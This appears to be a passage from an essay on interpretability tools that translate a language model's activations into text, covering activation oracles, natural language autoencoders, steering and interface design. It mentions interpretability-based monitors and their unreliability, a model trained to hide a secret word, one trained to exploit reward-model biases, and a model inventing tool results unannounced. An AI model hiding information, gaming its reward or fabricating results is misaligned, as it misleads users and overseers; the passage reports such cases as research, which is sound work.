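The model that contains a feature can also generate an explanation of it. *Self-explaining SAE features*, a 2024 post, describes a program that prompts the model with "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" and the start of an answer. At an early layer, the program replaces the activations at X with the feature's direction, multiplied by a chosen strength. The model then completes the definition as if the direction were a word. This method needs no example passages or larger model, so it costs less than the usual way of writing labels.

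The definition depends heavily on the strength. The model gives contradictory definitions when the strength is too low, and definitions general enough to fit almost any word when it is too high. The researchers therefore generated 32 definitions per feature at different strengths and ranked them by two signals. The first is the cosine similarity between the feature's direction and the activations at the end of the prompt, which suggests whether the model has picked up the feature at all. The second is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of its answer. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next word and grows as it spreads probability over more words, which tends to happen as definitions become generic.

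The researchers then checked by hand 100 Gemma 2B features for which a judging model had found that the definition disagreed with Neuronpedia's label. By a lenient standard, only the definition was right for 33 features and only the label for 9. By a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The labels were a weak baseline, because GPT-3.5 had written them from a handful of passages.

The method tends to give a word's meaning instead of the word. One feature was active on words beginning with "Char", and the model defined it as a gift (from "charity") or as something charming. A user reading those definitions would expect a feature about kindness. Asking the model to repeat "X" four times worked better for features like this.

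*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a small amount of fine-tuning made models much better at describing their own features. This took about a hundredth of the training data needed by a method that relies on the nearest known feature. Models were also better at explaining features from models similar to themselves, so a company might need a new explainer for each model it offers.

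### Translators trained to read activations

Users still can't learn from a feature's definition what the model was doing in their own conversation. Explaining that requires a translator that reads the activations themselves, which mix many features. Researchers have built two main kinds of translator.

An activation oracle answers questions. According to *Activation Oracles* (2025), it can take activations from one token or many, the difference between two sets of activations, or the direction of a single feature, together with a question in ordinary words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula for inserting them. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder, and after the second layer a program changes the placeholder's activations, r, to:

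r′ = r + ‖r‖ · h / ‖h‖

Here h is the list of numbers to be explained. The formula rescales h to the length of r, so if r has length 50, a feature direction of length 1 and a set of activations of length 400 are both rescaled to length 50. An oracle given only a feature's direction can therefore describe what the feature is about but not how strong it was.

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. These include questions about a hidden instruction the model received, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words before or after the activation. Researchers then test oracles on different problems, such as recovering a secret word from a model trained to hide it. Nobody can supply the correct answer to "Why did the chatbot recommend this hotel?", so an oracle has to generalise from easier questions to answer it.

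Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need known answers. Their structure resembles a sparse autoencoder's, except that a short piece of English takes the place of the list of features. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes four or five snippets about it. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, sees only those snippets and tries to recover the original numbers. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

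‖h − AR(z)‖²

where z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. It writes descriptions of an activation, and training makes the ones that lead to accurate reconstructions more likely.

That goal doesn't require readable English, and in early experiments some runs produced increasingly garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation, and by penalising the verbalizer for straying far from that style.

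They measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Training on the summaries alone reached an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished translators for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

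The question about Russian comes from a real case in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The translations showed that the model was treating one user as a Russian speaker long before it replied, though little in the prompt suggested this. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. A person searching a catalogue of features would have known what to type only if they already suspected this.

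Translation is slow, though, because each activation produces about 500 tokens. Explaining every token of a 400-token letter would produce 200,000. A product would have to pick a few tokens or combine them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text before translating them. This made it harder to recover a secret word, which was mostly visible at one point in the text, but easier to detect made-up content that ran through a whole passage, until the stretch became longer than the passage.

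### Anthropic's change of priorities

Such translators have become important at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that its interpretability team was moving away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

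The change came partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes a model's own account of its work less informative for both users and safety researchers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Cammarata, however, argues that the outlook for understanding models' mechanisms is better than many feared.

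The warning about reliability matters more for end users than for Anthropic's researchers, who can compare a translation with other evidence. A person in a chat window would usually see only one sentence and have no way to test it.

### Fluent sentences that are false

Translations often contain invented details. One translator, given a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's theme were more often true than statements about names or quotations, and that statements recurring across neighbouring tokens were more often true than isolated ones. They advise reading translations for themes. A designer could translate ten neighbouring tokens and show the user only what recurs.

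A false statement about the model's reasons is much harder for users to catch than one about the text. They can reread the text, but they have nothing to compare the stated reasons with.

Oracles may be worse in this respect, although most users would want to ask questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10%. When they asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle replied with a confident story about making a brand name memorable. A question also gives the oracle a hint about what to say. If a user asks whether the chatbot assumed they were Russian, the oracle could guess "yes" from the question alone, so an unprompted translation that mentions Russian is better evidence.

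Asking the translator how sure it is probably won't help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites research in which language models' stated confidence barely predicted whether their answers were correct, although a simple classifier trained on the models' activations could predict this. A confidence score in an interface should therefore come from a separate measurement.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the presentation makes matters worse. In its public announcement, Anthropic promised to turn "Claude's thoughts into text", and news outlets repeated the idea, but few lay readers will see the caveats in the technical paper. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator might treat a translation as testimony, or the lack of one as proof of innocence.

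### Reconstruction, steering and prediction

A good reconstruction shows that the verbalizer's description contains enough information to recover the activation, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the description can still be false. For example, the verbalizer might name the same king whenever it describes a text about Korean history. The reconstructor could learn to turn that name into the right numbers even if none of the texts mentioned the king.

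Some results count against the extreme version of this worry, that the translation is a private code. Paraphrasing a translation or putting it into French barely reduced reconstruction accuracy, so the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. Deleting true statements also reduced accuracy more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any one statement was true.

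Bazzani and Mossing provide stronger evidence for the objection. As they trained translators for the small model Qwen3-8B, reconstruction kept improving, but the translations became better at first and then worse at revealing which historical period a text came from and how the model was solving a maths problem. The reconstruction score alone would not have shown this decline.

Steering tests whether the content of a translation affects the output. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the translation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, along with related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results, Δ, to the model's activations:

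h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were garbled. In another test, the model's instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translation made the model much more likely to give the user an odd number.

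Šekrst and Geld accept that these edits affect the model, but doubt that they show it held a "belief" about rewards. An internal record of the instructions, or a tendency to favour even numbers, could respond to steering in the same way. This distinction matters to someone asking why the model acted as it did, but matters little to someone who only wants to know what it was attending to.

Predicting behaviour is the hardest test, and translators have done poorly on it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether a language model could predict if editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of three tools for reading activations, which included natural language autoencoders, led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night refining how to use them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoders' translations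 usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but the causal link was explicit in only 0.6% of cases.

Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar limit when they gave Qwen a misleading hint in a multiple-choice question. After the first 100 of 500 training steps, translators got no better at showing whether the hint had influenced a wrong answer. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the hint.

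For an end user's "why" question, rerunning the request with a detail changed may therefore be more useful than translating activations. If a chatbot says it chose an expensive hotel because the user mentioned an anniversary, a program can remove the anniversary and check whether the recommendation changes. In the Russian case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian.

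Bazzani and Mossing made the translations substantially more accurate by training with a judging model that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones. When they did this throughout training, the translations became vague and full of hedges, so they did it only for the final 50 steps. But the judge can check only statements about the text, so the model's reasons remain as hard to verify as before.

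Translations could be used to warn users that a model may have made up a result. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Translations of the invented passages sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the translator, but a warning such as "check this figure" could be useful without being right every time.

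### An assistant that chooses the features

In the second design, the user types a request such as "make this warmer". An assistant would then look for features whose labels and effects match the request, try several on the user's text, keep the best result and report what it changed.

Parts of this already work in research tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons in open-weight models, based on each neuron's description, the passages that activate it most, and what it contributes to the output. The chosen neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on examples. This suggests that a program can do much of the browsing, at least for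 the behaviours safety researchers care about, but it is weaker evidence for qualities such as warmth in a letter.

Bo and colleagues studied a chatbot that learned from users' complaints. It is closer to a consumer product, but the researchers had prepared its steering directions in advance, so it did not have to choose among features.

An assistant could work without a catalogue. The reconstructor already turns sentences into activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier system, HyperSteer, that turns a written request into a steering direction. The user would get an adjustment made for their request, but would have no feature page to inspect and no record of what the same adjustment had done before.

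Prompting generally works better than steering, so when a user makes a request in plain language, the assistant should usually rewrite the text. Features would be worth using when the user wants fine control over how strong a change is, or a setting that persists across documents.

The assistant also has to base its report on the text itself rather than on the feature's label. If it turned down Gemma's disclaimer feature and relied on the label, it would correctly report fewer disclaimers but miss the switch to "we". It could report both if it compared the two drafts. It should record which features it changed and by how much, so that a user can undo one change without losing the rest.

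### Plain answers with features behind them

A sentence can connect things that a catalogue lists separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. Its features covered individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that linked them. The sparse autoencoder had been trained only on general text, and the investigators were programs, so the comparison doesn't show that people would do better with sentences.

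Translations can also reveal what a model has picked up but doesn't report. Qwen3-8B guessed a blogger's age group, a writer's native language and the period of a book more accurately from translations of its own activations than from the text itself, with almost every wording of the question. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone. Asking a strong model to read a text is therefore a better way to learn about the text. Translation is more useful for learning what a particular model has inferred, such as the assumptions about age and income that TalkTuner displayed.

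With plain-language answers, users lose mainly the ability to browse. They get answers only to questions they think to ask, so the interface again depends on recall. Comparison is also harder. A feature activation of 30 in one letter and 10 in another is a clear difference, but two paragraphs of description don't give a measure of degree, and translating the same activation twice can produce different wording. A catalogue's labels can be as wrong as a translation, but users can check a label by typing a sentence into a test box, and they have no such way to check a statement like "the model assumed you were in a hurry".

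The two approaches could share one interface. The user would first see a short answer, and could select a phrase to open the active features that support it, with example passages and a box for trying other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translations generally agreed with the features active at the same point, but were often more specific. A program could compare the two and grey out any part of the answer that no active feature supports. For example, if the answer said the model took the writer for a Russian nurse, but the active features covered Russia and nothing medical, "nurse" would appear in grey. The user would know to doubt that word, although it might still be correct, because feature dictionaries have gaps.
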